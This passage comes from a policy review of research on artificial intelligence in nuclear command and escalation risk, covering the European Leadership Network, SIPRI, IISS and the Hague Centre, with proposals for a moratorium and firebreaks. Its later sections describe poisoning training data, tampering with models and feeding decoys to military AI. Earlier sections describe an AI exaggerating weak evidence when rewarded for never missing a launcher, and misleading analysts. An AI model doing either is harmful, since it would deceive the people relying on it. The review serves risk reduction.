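| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

Suppose an air force wants a large model to study satellite images, detect missile launchers leaving their base and warn duty officers. The model's transparency is poor because the officers cannot see why it identified a shape as a launcher. It is also versatile, performs well and improves with scale, and Saltini associates all of these traits with new risks. The model could be unreliable because it might report a launcher that is not there, or an enemy might fool it with decoys or altered data. It might also exaggerate weak evidence if its developers had rewarded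 it mainly for never missing a launcher.

Identifying preparations for a launch is a high-impact function. The system is semi-autonomous because an officer decides whether to pass the warning on. Together, these two factors would make this a high-risk use.

A smaller program that only recognised objects in images would be less versatile, but it could still be high-risk. Saltini warned against using opaque, error-prone vision models in satellite analysis. If the air force used the large model only to write training exercises, the impact would fall to low.

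Reading satellite images is also a form of sensor-data analysis, which the framework rates as moderate, so a government that wanted the system in this example could choose that description to get a lower rating. The framework has no scores or weights for deciding which description should apply. It also doesn't establish whether full autonomy in a moderate-impact function is worse than light automation in a high-impact one. Saltini presented the framework as an initial concept and left the scoring to later work.

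### The moratorium and the talks

Saltini asked the P5 to agree quickly on a moratorium on putting high-risk models into the areas of nuclear command where a failure would do most harm. The main concern was large language models and similar general-purpose models. Some passages seem to apply the moratorium to all of nuclear command, but the fullest statement of the proposal limits it to the highest-risk areas.

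In Saltini's report, the moratorium would last until the models were "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks had been solved, but in the summary on the network's website, it would last until governments had developed and agreed a comprehensive risk framework. Diplomats could conceivably agree a framework in a few years, but complete interpretability might never be achieved. In 2025 Saltini wrote that no existing technique could make a large, complex model interpretable without some loss of performance. The website's version is more practical, although it would allow the moratorium to end while the models were still opaque.

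For less risky models, Saltini proposed talks at two levels. American officials would meet their Chinese and Russian counterparts to discuss keeping human control over nuclear systems and the danger of relying too much on automation. Track-2 talks among outside experts would cover technical questions, such as how to make human oversight work and how to test whether a system is reliable. AI companies would advise the participants. This division makes sense because only officials can commit a government, and outside experts can compare testing methods without disclosing what their own country has built.

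Saltini also made several smaller proposals. The P5 could describe their plans for managing AI risk in national reports to Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings. They could also do a "fear mapping", in which each government tells the others which nuclear uses of AI worry it most. This would take little effort and could correct some mistaken fears. A third proposal, a shared laboratory where countries would test their AI applications for weaknesses, seems much less feasible, because governments would be reluctant to show rivals the flaws in software connected with their nuclear forces.

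### The 2025 brief for the European Union

By February 2025 Saltini had left the network's staff and was an expert at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre. The network republished a policy brief Saltini had written for a seminar of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, the EU-funded group of European institutes that advises on arms control.

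In the brief, Saltini asks for research to identify thresholds for using AI, on the principle that no AI failure should ever lead to catastrophe. The brief does not repeat the call for a moratorium, perhaps because its audience is now the EU, which has no nuclear forces of its own and could not impose one.

The brief also improved the framework by adding redundancy, meaning other systems that still work if the AI fails. The image-reading model in the example above would be dangerous as the only source of a warning but might be useful alongside independent sensors. Saltini extended the analysis to intelligence and conventional military systems outside nuclear command, because their errors could reach the people who make nuclear decisions. Avin and Amadae had made a similar point for SIPRI in 2019.

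Saltini asked the EU to do three things. The first was to lead the international discussion, perhaps by setting up a task force before the next summit in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which began in 2023. The second was to press for AI to be on the agenda of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a working paper for the 2026 review conference. The third was to fund research into how an AI failure might lead to nuclear escalation.

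The treaty turned out to be a poor route to agreement. Its 2026 conference ended without consensus on an outcome document, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

### Firebreaks

The network also works with the Arms Control Association in Washington and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in California on Firebreaks, a project funded by the Carnegie Corporation. According to the network's *Firebreaks* page, the partners start from the view that researchers have described the dangers of AI in nuclear operations thoroughly but have offered only "tentative and scattershot" solutions. They consider keeping a human in the loop necessary but not enough to prevent every kind of accident.

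The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes John Shanahan, a retired American general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. He warns that AI which combines many sources into one picture of a conflict "may create false confidence" in that picture. A leader could then keep full authority over a launch and still base the decision on an error.

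The partners plan to draw up a list of specific policies and test them in tabletop exercises for the United States. They will then ask experts on other nuclear-armed countries whether the policies would work there. The European Leadership Network will contribute mainly at this last stage, when its European contacts will be most useful.

The Firebreaks project does not appear to have published a report under its own name in 2026. Neither the European Leadership Network's project page nor the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* notice lists one. The association held a public discussion in September, which it describes in *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*, and its magazine ran two articles on the subject in November. One of them, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. The other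 has almost the same title as the project and may be a product of it, but the magazine's listing does not connect the two.

Other writing from the partners suggests what a firebreak might be. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's executive director, proposed in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated firebreaks in their command systems. These firebreaks would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Gryazin's commentary for the European Leadership Network uses the word for layers of protection that stop an AI tool from reaching data or functions outside its authorised role.

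In the satellite example, a firebreak could let the model send messages to analysts but not connect it to the network that carries alert orders. SIPRI's team proposed something similar in 2020, with a person as the only link between warning and launch systems. A government can install such a barrier without waiting for its rivals to agree, which is an advantage over a moratorium. But the barrier would not stop the model from misleading the analysts.

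### Could a moratorium work?

The obvious difficulty is verification, which was also a problem for the ban on automated command that SIPRI's team considered. Saltini acknowledged in 2025 that there was no simple way to verify even a promise that humans would have the final say. Checking for a particular type of AI model would surely be harder.

Gryazin proposes beginning with confidence-building measures while any treaty negotiations continue. Governments could exchange their principles for human control, give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and set up procedures for communicating about AI incidents. Kimball goes further and wants independent audits and regular reports from military officials. A government determined to cheat could probably evade all of these measures. But a moratorium also protects each country from mistakes by its own software, whatever its rivals do.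 This argument is strongest while the models are unreliable, because secretly using one becomes more attractive as they improve.

Defining the banned systems may be an even greater problem for Saltini's proposal. The framework can put the same function in two categories, and nuclear command has no clear boundary because it draws on intelligence systems that serve many other purposes. Saltini tried to make the framework usable with future models by judging their characteristics instead of naming a technology. Countries could also start by applying a framework to their own forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a similar one for the United States, which would at least show whether officials can apply it consistently.

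Regulating what the software does might be easier, because diplomats wouldn't have to agree on what counts as a large language model. Governments could, for instance, agree that no AI system will recommend a nuclear strike, whatever type of model it uses. Gryazin proposes a minimum standard that also doesn't depend on the type of model. Leaders would have to know when AI had produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to ignore it.

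It is also unclear why a government would give up a technology it expects to be useful. Saltini's own evidence is discouraging, since all five states feared falling behind. Some analysts also object to the idea that AI should stay out of nuclear command. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues for restricted use in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that better detection could strengthen deterrence if governments manage the hazards well.

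Saltini's moratorium would preserve many of these benefits because it would permit low-risk uses such as maintenance and training. Perry World House argues that cooperation on AI in nuclear forces might be easier than cooperation on other nuclear or AI questions, and has begun a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington could accept. A ban on AI that recommends nuclear options to a leader seems the most promising place to start. Governments would be more reluctant to give up AI in early warning, because more accurate detection of attacks could also prevent false alarms.

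## What has SIPRI added since 2024 on AI and nuclear weapons?

Starting in September 2024, SIPRI published four papers on AI and nuclear weapons in little more than a year. They add to its 2020 report mainly by looking more closely at AI outside the nuclear forces, such as software that picks conventional targets. A government could keep AI out of its nuclear command entirely and still face a nuclear crisis that such software had helped to cause. SIPRI's researchers also set out what governments could agree to do about this, but concede that outsiders could hardly check most of these measures.

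### What the nuclear-armed states were building

Vladislav Chernavskikh's SIPRI background paper *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines how much progress armed forces had made with newer kinds of AI. These include foundation models, the large general-purpose models that worried Saltini. Developers can adapt them to a particular task with relatively few examples. The paper covers all nine nuclear-armed states, including Israel, which the 2020 team had left out.

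Many of the projects Chernavskikh found were for detection. The US Navy had added commercial machine learning to underwater drones it already owned, and the resulting threat-detection system took only a year to develop. Australia, Britain and the United States were working on software to process sonar data faster and track Chinese submarines. India planned to launch 50 surveillance satellites equipped with AI. Some outside experts concluded from a Chinese data set that China's navy probably already used deep learning to recognise ships.

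A few projects concerned nuclear delivery systems. Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, had almost finished its tests, and Kim Jong Un wanted AI in North Korea's nuclear torpedoes. Armed forces were also trying out language models for staff work. The Pentagon had set up a task force on these models in 2023, and China reportedly used a commercial chatbot to improve its combat simulations.

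None of these examples is a machine-learning system inside nuclear command. Chernavskikh warned that they did not amount to fully operational advanced AI, and that information on nuclear plans was "severely limited". The examples are evidence that nuclear-armed states are putting machine learning into conventional surveillance that could also help them find an enemy's nuclear weapons, but they provide almost no evidence of how these states run their own nuclear forces. AI has improved greatly since 2024, so the list probably understates what armed forces use today.

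Chernavskikh also gave reasons to expect slow adoption of AI in nuclear forces. Engineers would have to rebuild much of an old command system before it could work with a large model. Classified data might make up for the shortage of real nuclear crises to learn from, but so few people could see the data that hardly anyone could check the model. Governments also keep their nuclear threats vague so that an enemy fears a response without knowing exactly what would trigger it. Software that advises on such threats might handle that vagueness poorly.

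Another barrier was access to chips and expertise. By the end of 2023, American developers had produced 109 foundation models, Chinese developers 20 and British developers eight. The United States and its allies accounted for 92 per cent of the value of the world's chip supply chain. This argument has held up least well, because countries can download models instead of training their own. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, report that the Chinese army had already adapted a public model from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis.

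### How conventional AI could lead to nuclear use

In June 2025 SIPRI published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, which looks only at AI in non-nuclear roles. Those roles matter because conventional and nuclear forces are entangled, as the 2020 report had described. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Chernavskikh and Palayer explain how AI could make this overlap more dangerous by shortening the time for decisions, biasing advice and threatening second-strike forces.

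Software that processes sensor data quickly lets an armed force find a target, choose a weapon and strike sooner. Its opponent has to react faster and may install similar software to keep up. Officers on both sides then have less time to check each report, so errors they would otherwise have caught can reach the people deciding whether to escalate.

The danger is greatest where nuclear forces are on high alert, as in Russia and the United States. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to catch a mistake. But this difference may be shrinking. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a retired Chinese missile officer who said that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. It also cites analysts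 who think India is moving towards launch on warning.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and officers need four minutes to detect and assess it, the leader has six minutes left. Software that halved the officers' time would raise that to eight. The gain would disappear if the enemy used its own software to mount several attacks at once, each of which needed assessing. The net effect depends on how both sides use the technology, and nobody has measured it.

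The most striking real case is the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one of the strikes hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had an interest in stressing the danger, and the missile's speed and the short distance left so little time, not its guidance software. The case is better evidence of why Pakistan might want AI to help it respond than of AI causing the problem.

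A military decision-support system may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, and it can influence a leader in all three roles. Even a system that only describes can influence a leader through what it leaves out. For example, a map might show every enemy unit near the border without showing that half of them are going home.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect AI to be much worse at judging an enemy's intentions than at calculating where a ballistic missile will land. The missile's path follows from physics, but whether an enemy is moving its launchers to fire them or to hide them depends on what its leaders intend. If an AI system recommends a strike based on such a judgement, officers who cannot see how it reached that recommendation may accept it because they have no time to work out an alternative.

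Automation bias explains why people might follow bad advice, but not why the advice would favour acting over waiting. A system could just as well recommend patience, and automation bias would then help to prevent a war. The bias towards acting is less well documented than automation bias. The paper relies mainly on the escalation simulation by Rivera and colleagues that Saltini also used. The models in that simulation were not military systems and are now old.

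Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring several people to approve any use of nuclear weapons. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can decide alone, while China may require a group to authorise it. A group has more chances to spot an error, although that advantage shrinks if all its members have read the same AI-generated briefing.

**Autonomous threats to second-strike forces.** "Counterforce" attacks target an enemy's military forces, including its nuclear weapons. As the 2020 report had warned, smarter drones and conventional missiles could make such attacks more effective, and a government that expected to lose its launchers might fire them first. Its rival might also become bolder, thinking it could destroy the launchers without starting a nuclear war.

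Destroying silo fields, submarines and several air bases still takes many powerful weapons, however good the software is. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore expect the biggest arsenals to remain fairly secure and worry more about the smaller arsenals of India, North Korea and Pakistan. They think fear of advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

*Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) describes Spider Web, a Ukrainian operation that partly tested this argument in June 2025. Ukraine sent 117 drones, trained with AI and reportedly costing at most a few thousand dollars each, against airfields across Russia. They disabled an estimated 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers. A country with no nuclear weapons had used cheap drones to weaken a nuclear force, though it is less clear how much the AI mattered compared with surprise.

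The predicted nuclear response did not follow. Some Russian military bloggers called for one, but officials did not. Russia still had its missile submarines and land-based missiles, so the attack is weak evidence of how a country with a small arsenal would react. Some evidence also suggests that drones had already affected Russian policy. The nuclear doctrine that Russia adopted in November 2024 lists drone attacks among the air and space attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

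### A crisis with no AI in the nuclear forces

These dangers could combine in a crisis. The following example is hypothetical, and each step depends on an assumption. A and B are nuclear-armed neighbours, and neither uses AI in its nuclear forces. B has the smaller arsenal, mostly on mobile launchers. A blames B for a terrorist attack and prepares a conventional strike.

1. A's planners ask a decision-support system which targets would do most to ground B's air force. It ranks an air base first but doesn't mention that a bunker nearby houses part of B's nuclear command. Assumption: the software lacks this information or fails to display it. This is plausible, since governments keep such sites secret.
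2. A's officers approve the list within minutes. Assumption: they trust the ranking because they are in a hurry and the system is usually right. Studies of other automated equipment support this, but there is no public evidence about a system like this one.
3. A fires fast cruise missiles, and B has less than a minute to judge what they are carrying. Assumption: B believes the missiles could be nuclear. Pakistan faced this question in May 2025.
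4. The warheads are conventional, but the explosions cut some of B's links to its nuclear forces. A's autonomous drones are also searching for air-defence radars above roads that B's launchers use. B decides that A is hunting its nuclear weapons. Assumption: B's leaders see a plan where there was only an accident. Entanglement makes this mistake easier, but they could also wait for more information.
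5. B moves its launchers out of their shelters to protect them, and A's intelligence software reports preparations for a launch. Assumption: the software misreads a defensive move and nobody corrects it. This follows from the weakness of AI at judging intentions, not from any known case.
6. A attacks the launchers with conventional missiles, and B fires a nuclear weapon before it can lose the rest. Assumption: B's leaders would rather start a nuclear war than lose their deterrent. No government has ever made this choice, so the step rests entirely on reasoning.

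If each of the six assumptions had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole sequence would occur in one of every 64 such crises. The real odds are unknown, and they would differ between steps because a government that already believes it is under nuclear attack will interpret the next event based on that belief.

Each of these steps could happen without AI. People can choose a bad target or misread an enemy's movements on their own, and fast missiles would leave B little time in any case. AI makes the bad target, the hasty approval and the misreading more likely, which suggests that it worsens an old risk more than it creates a new one. Chernavskikh and Palayer raise this question but leave it open.

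The sequence is easiest to stop near the beginning. A could require a senior officer to ask what nuclear equipment might be near each target on the list. This fits the paper's proposals to train operators to challenge AI advice and to check that advice against other sources, and A could do it without a treaty.

### Why rules are hard to write

In the March 2025 paper, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan considered what governments might agree on. They compared five texts on military AI from China, the United States, the UN and the REAIM summits, and looked for measures that would also work for nuclear forces. They sorted the measures by whether they raise awareness of the risks, keep people responsible, make systems safe or protect systems from attack.

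Many of the measures would be hard to apply to nuclear weapons. A promise that military AI will comply with the laws of war adds little, since it is hard to imagine a nuclear strike that would comply with them. Common testing standards would be useful, but secrecy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limit what states can tell each other about nuclear weapons. Only one of the five texts dealt explicitly with attacks on AI systems, although Chernavskikh had listed vulnerability to such attacks among the technology's main weaknesses.

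Diplomats must also decide which software a rule covers. If they set a technical limit, such as a maximum model size, better-designed models may soon do the same job while staying under it. The three researchers therefore proposed two levels of rules. All nine nuclear-armed states would promise to keep human control over nuclear decisions. They would then add limits for particular command or delivery systems, and revise these as the technology changed.

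Unlike Saltini's moratorium, this plan doesn't depend on defining a dangerous class of models. Its weakness is that the general promise comes first and requires little of governments, so they could make it and never set the specific limits.

Verification would be difficult at both levels, as with the earlier proposals. Even an inspector who could examine the software would struggle to show how much it had influenced a human decision. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan call the access needed for verification "practically impossible", even between cooperating states.

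### The options of October 2025

The October report found that governments meant different things by human control. The United States, for instance, has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, but requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for other weapons. The looser standard applies to the conventional systems that worried Chernavskikh and Palayer.

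In closed meetings, some officials from countries without nuclear weapons objected to the principle of human control itself. They said that promising it might seem to legitimize a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

The table shows the main practical steps that Su and colleagues went on to list. They say little about monitoring compliance, so the last column is mostly inference from the verification problems described above.

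| Option | What it would restrict | Who would agree it | How compliance could be seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on human control | Nuclear decisions made by software | All nuclear-armed states, perhaps with Security Council support | The promise would be public, but outsiders could not check what happens in practice |
| Safety standards for AI in nuclear-related systems | Untested or high-risk software | Each government, with its contractors | National regulators could check in secret; other countries would see only published rules |
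| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed vehicles that operate by themselves, perhaps including any that could carry nuclear weapons | As many states as possible, above all the nuclear-armed ones | Satellites might spot tests of large vehicles, but not their software |
| Limits on drones and similar weapons | Attacks on nuclear sites, and some exports | Individual states, rivals or exporting countries | Attacks and some exports would become visible afterwards |
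| Rules of conduct | Provocative activities, such as using AI to track submarines | Pairs of rivals, or the navies of a region | Each side could watch the other's ships and complain, but much tracking is covert |
| Hotlines for AI incidents | Nothing; they would let governments explain an incident | Pairs of rivals, such as India and Pakistan | Each side could test whether the other answers |
| National statements on AI and nuclear weapons | Nothing directly | Each nuclear-armed state for itself | Anyone could read them, but outsiders could not confirm them |

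The rules of conduct have the best precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, and in 1989 on avoiding dangerous military activities. These rules cover what a vessel does, so a captain can report a breach without knowing whether a person or a program was steering. They would not help with a decision-support system in a headquarters, because outsiders cannot observe what the system does.

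Su and colleagues cite the ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an example of a goal governments could easily achieve soon, because no such weapon is thought to be in service. That seems optimistic, since Russia would have to give up or redesign Poseidon, which it has already tested. The researchers also suggest extending the ban to vehicles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, so that states could not evade it by calling a vehicle conventional. The wider ban could affect America's new B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons and is designed to fly with or without a crew. Russia and the United States, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, would therefore have the most to lose.

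In March 2025, SIPRI's researchers thought a separate forum for governments to discuss AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable. By October they called such a forum unrealistic, because relations between the nuclear-armed states were poor and their technical abilities unequal. They preferred to use existing meetings, such as the REAIM summits and an American-led initiative on nuclear disarmament that includes states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

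### The workshops and the work of 2026

SIPRI held two workshops on the subject in 2025 but has published only short accounts of them. The 16–17 June workshop, "Priorities at the AI–Nuclear Nexus", was part of the project behind the March and October papers, which Germany's foreign ministry funded. According to SIPRI, participants discussed how states were adding AI to nuclear and conventional systems, how to keep people involved in decisions, and where to draw red lines. SIPRI's notice does not name the participants or report any conclusions.

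The workshop in Stockholm on 22–23 September, funded by the Carnegie Corporation, continued the work on escalation. Diplomats and experts attended, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, though SIPRI does not name the seven. They worked through three scenarios to decide whether military AI creates new risks of escalation or worsens existing ones. SIPRI has not publicly described the scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell which steps the participants found convincing.

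SIPRI promised a publication based on the September discussions. Its list of AI publications does not include one, but the list also omits Wan's January 2026 paper, so it may be incomplete. The 2018 and 2019 workshops are much better documented.

Wan's paper is the main addition of 2026. It treats AI as one of several technologies, along with cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons, that let a conflict spread from one kind of warfare to another. SIPRI presented the work to officials and experts in Stockholm that January. The 2026 SIPRI yearbook also has a chapter on the broader subject of AI and international security.

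Wan also discusses AI-generated disinformation in a nuclear crisis, a danger that the June 2025 paper did not examine. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, mainstream media in both countries broadcast false AI-generated material about successful strikes and captured territory. India's chief of defence staff said that countering fake news had taken up 15 per cent of the armed forces' time. Wan thinks the disinformation could easily have led to a longer war, and possibly to a direct nuclear confrontation, but gives no example of a minister or commander who acted on it.

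## What have IISS and other European institutes contributed?

IISS has contributed much less on this subject than SIPRI or the European Leadership Network. It does not appear to have published its own report on AI in nuclear command, and the fullest treatment under its name is a journal article by an academic from King's College London. The most detailed work from elsewhere in Europe is a March 2025 study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which surveyed experts on how AI and four other technologies could affect strategic stability.

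### What IISS has published

IISS has mostly covered subjects adjacent to AI and nuclear risk. Benjamin Rhode wrote a short IISS briefing on AI and offensive cyber weapons in 2019, and Fabian Hoffmann and William Alberque wrote an IISS paper on non-nuclear weapons with strategic effects in 2022. *Deterring or Spiralling?*, the Hague Centre study by Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), cites both. It uses Rhode's briefing to support the claim that an AI-enabled cyber weapon could rewrite its own code to exploit a newly found flaw, with no operator guiding it.

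IISS also makes a podcast on arms control. In the episode *Artificial intelligence controls with Simona Soare*, recorded in November 2023, Alberque and Soare discussed autonomous weapons, facial recognition and efforts to govern military AI. Later seasons covered nuclear-armed states and countries that gave up nuclear programmes. The podcast's episode descriptions do not connect AI with nuclear weapons.

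The European Leadership Network's 2023 review of British thinking gives a similar impression. Saltini found fairly little British research on AI and nuclear decisions, most of it by a small group of experts. The review lists King's College London, Chatham House and the network itself as active, but not IISS. One omission is weak evidence, but IISS is best at assessing forces that already exist, and hardly anything about AI inside nuclear command is public.

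IISS's journal *Survival* has contributed more, largely by publishing outside authors. Anna Gielas argued there in 2025 that designers of autonomous weapons must keep operators actively engaged, because people who only watch a screen lose their readiness to intervene. In 2026, Nathan Orlando wrote in the journal about how human judgement has helped avert the use of nuclear weapons.

### Kenneth Payne's comparison with nuclear weapons

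Writing earlier from King's College, Payne (2018) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI could change strategy more than nuclear weapons had. Nuclear weapons made war far more destructive, but people still decided whether to threaten, bluff or back down, and they still misread each other. A machine does not reach decisions as a person does, so handing it some of those decisions would change how they are made, which nuclear weapons had not done.

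Payne thought small differences in quality would matter much more in AI than in nuclear weapons. North Korea's crude arsenal can deter a far stronger country because a few warheads would do intolerable damage. But in a battle between two AI systems, the slightly faster and more accurate one might win every time. Nobody could be sure before the war which system was better, so two rival governments might both expect to win and take risks accordingly.

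Payne also worried about states that were too confident, whereas SIPRI's team in 2020 emphasised the danger of a weak state that feared losing its deterrent. Payne thought a nuclear arsenal would limit the danger from overconfidence unless the stronger side's AI could prevent retaliation altogether.

Payne also expected AI to favour the attacker, for two reasons. An attacker chooses when to begin, and fast enough software might overwhelm the defence before it could recover. People also value what they already hold more than what they might gain, which strengthens a defender's resolve, but software lacks this bias. The argument about speed seems stronger, although, as Payne acknowledged, a defender can automate too.

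The weakest part of the article today is its assumption that AI would be free of human bias. Payne imagined an "oracle" that would test leaders' favourite theories and spare them from groupthink. The leading systems of 2018, such as those that had won at Go and poker, maximised a score, whereas language models learn from human writing and can absorb its prejudices. Anwar Mhajne, writing in the same 2026 issue of *Survival* as Orlando, argued that AI in combat can make human biases look neutral. An oracle also helps only if leaders listen to it, and players in the European Leadership Network's exercises seemed to trust AI mainly when it agreed with them.

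Even so, the idea that AI will matter most as an adviser has lasted. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, plays down the prospect of machines making launch decisions. It argues mainly that AI will change how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining when they know very little about what an enemy will do. That could be useful in peacetime planning, when analysts have weeks to question the software's reasoning, but it would be more dangerous in a crisis, when they have minutes.

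On arms control, Payne expected informal norms to follow the technology and law to come later still, because the military advantages were large and states would struggle to define AI or monitor compliance. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), is more hopeful. It treats the taboo on nuclear weapons as a sign that states could come to stigmatise unethical uses of AI, and recommends starting with reciprocal steps to reduce risk. But the nuclear taboo developed after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so it is not an encouraging model for preventing a first disaster.

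### The Hague Centre's survey

Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto asked whether shared worries about new weapons could give European governments and China something to negotiate about. They spent 2024 reading official documents and academic research, and discussed their main ideas with an expert panel at the REAIM summit in Seoul that September. They also ran a survey, which sets their study apart from the work of SIPRI and the European Leadership Network.

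They approached 25 specialists in strategic stability, deterrence and disarmament, from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. The experts scored five technologies from 1 to 5 for their impact on stability in each of several military tasks. The technologies were AI, cyberweapons, hypersonic missiles, space systems and directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

Ellison and colleagues do not state how many of the 25 answered, but their percentages suggest the numbers. Every figure for hypersonic missiles is a multiple of four, which is consistent with 25 answers. The figures for AI fit 21 answers, allowing for some uneven rounding, so four people probably skipped those questions. Each answer on AI would then be worth almost five percentage points.

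For each task, the table gives the share of experts who scored AI at 4 or 5 and the technology that the most experts scored that highly.

| Task | AI | Highest-scoring technology |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an enemy's targeting and its analysis of attacks | 66% | Space systems, 81% |
| Deceiving an enemy's surveillance | 52% | AI and cyberweapons, 52% each |
| Disrupting communications and early warning | 42% | Space systems, 85% |
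| Delegating launch authority, possibly to machines | 42% | AI, 42% |
| Hiding one's own forces | 28% | Space systems, 42% |
| Striking first to disarm an enemy | 24% | Hypersonic missiles, 68% |
| Attacking without warning | 19% | Hypersonic missiles, 56% |
| Protecting forces with missile defence | 19% | Space systems, 47% |

The experts expected AI to do more to confuse an enemy's command system than to destroy its weapons. Ellison and colleagues think this is because AI mainly supports other weapons. For example, software can help find a missile launcher, but another weapon has to destroy it.

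These numbers are only a rough guide. AI's lead over cyberweapons in the first row comes from about three people. The scores also measure the size of an effect, not its direction, so an expert who thought AI would make a country's forces safer could have given it a 5. Ellison and colleagues do not break the answers down by region or say whether any of the East Asian experts were Chinese, so the survey cannot show that Europeans and Chinese share the same worries. This is the main point they needed to establish, and they rely on their reading of Chinese publications for it.

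### Poisoned data and the dead hand

The study is more specific than the survey about how someone could use AI against a command system. If a country trains software to recognise mobile missile launchers in satellite images, an enemy could slip wrongly labelled images into the training data. It could also tamper with the personal devices on which parts of a model are trained, so that the errors pass into the finished version. The hardest attack would be to break into the network and replace the whole model.

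An enemy might be able to mislead the software by faking its inputs, without tampering with the software itself. Ellison and colleagues mention altered satellite imagery and false signals. NATO researchers have recorded cases in which image-recognition software mistook tanks for cars and missed tents.

Whether such deception is destabilising depends on what the deceiver wants the other side to believe. A country that fools its rival's software into missing its launchers makes its own second-strike capability safer, and may feel less pressure to fire early in a crisis. This is close to ordinary camouflage, which nuclear-armed states have always used. The study concentrates on the danger that a country faking launch preparations could provoke the attack it hoped to deter.

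Ellison and colleagues consider a retaliation system like the Soviet Dead Hand by far the most destabilising use of AI. They quote Valery Yarynich, one of Dead Hand's designers, who described a safeguard missing from many accounts. If the system detected a nuclear explosion but could still reach the general staff, it would wait between 15 minutes and an hour. If it found no further sign of attack, it would shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders.

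Lowther and McGiffin called for an American version in 2019 and again in 2024. They argued that the system could detect an attack faster and carry out responses the president had chosen in advance. Ellison and colleagues see no clear reason why such a system would deter an enemy better than an announced policy of launch on warning. They also object that it would deny the president's lawful successor the choice of ending the war. The second objection is stronger because it would apply even if the software worked perfectly.

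Yet only 42% of the experts gave a high score to delegating launch authority to AI. They may have thought such a system dangerous but unlikely, and the survey did not let them rate danger and likelihood separately.

A more immediate concern is that military staff could get used to approving whatever the software recommends. The study cites press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system for choosing targets in Gaza, whose users reportedly did not have to check why it had picked someone. Ellison and colleagues fear that nuclear crews who trained with a dead hand would learn the same habit. The reported problem with Lavender was a rule that excused officers from checking, whereas automation bias is usually described as a failing of individuals.

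### Fear of China's AI, and European restraint

In several closed sessions described in the study, senior American officials who worked on defence and export controls could not name any Chinese AI programme that was causing their concern about stability. They may have been protecting secrets. But if they had nothing specific in mind, this would support SIPRI's argument that governments react to weapons that do not yet exist.

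Ellison and colleagues recommend that European governments signal to Beijing by limiting their own use of AI in military systems, especially those that inform decisions to use force. They also want Europe to keep talking to China through officials and outside experts. Europe can do both without waiting for a treaty. Most European states have no nuclear weapons, so the limits would apply mostly to conventional systems, where SIPRI's researchers also came to see much of the danger.

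China probably would not respond to European restraint. According to the study, China stays out of most arms control mainly because it believes the United States is hostile. European restraint would not change American forces. China also declined to endorse the plan for military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul. The better argument for restraint may be that it would protect European armed forces from errors by their own software.

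In their recommendations, Ellison and colleagues also overstate a pledge by China and the United States, describing it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command. As they correctly explain in their introduction, the two countries pledged in November 2024 only that AI would not replace human control over nuclear weapons. That leaves both free to use AI in early warning or to advise a president.

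### James Johnson's war scenarios

The Hague Centre also runs the secretariat of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit in 2023. The commission's expert notes include *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* by James Johnson (2025), who has written extensively on AI and nuclear strategy. The note uses two fictional wars to show how AI could speed up escalation.

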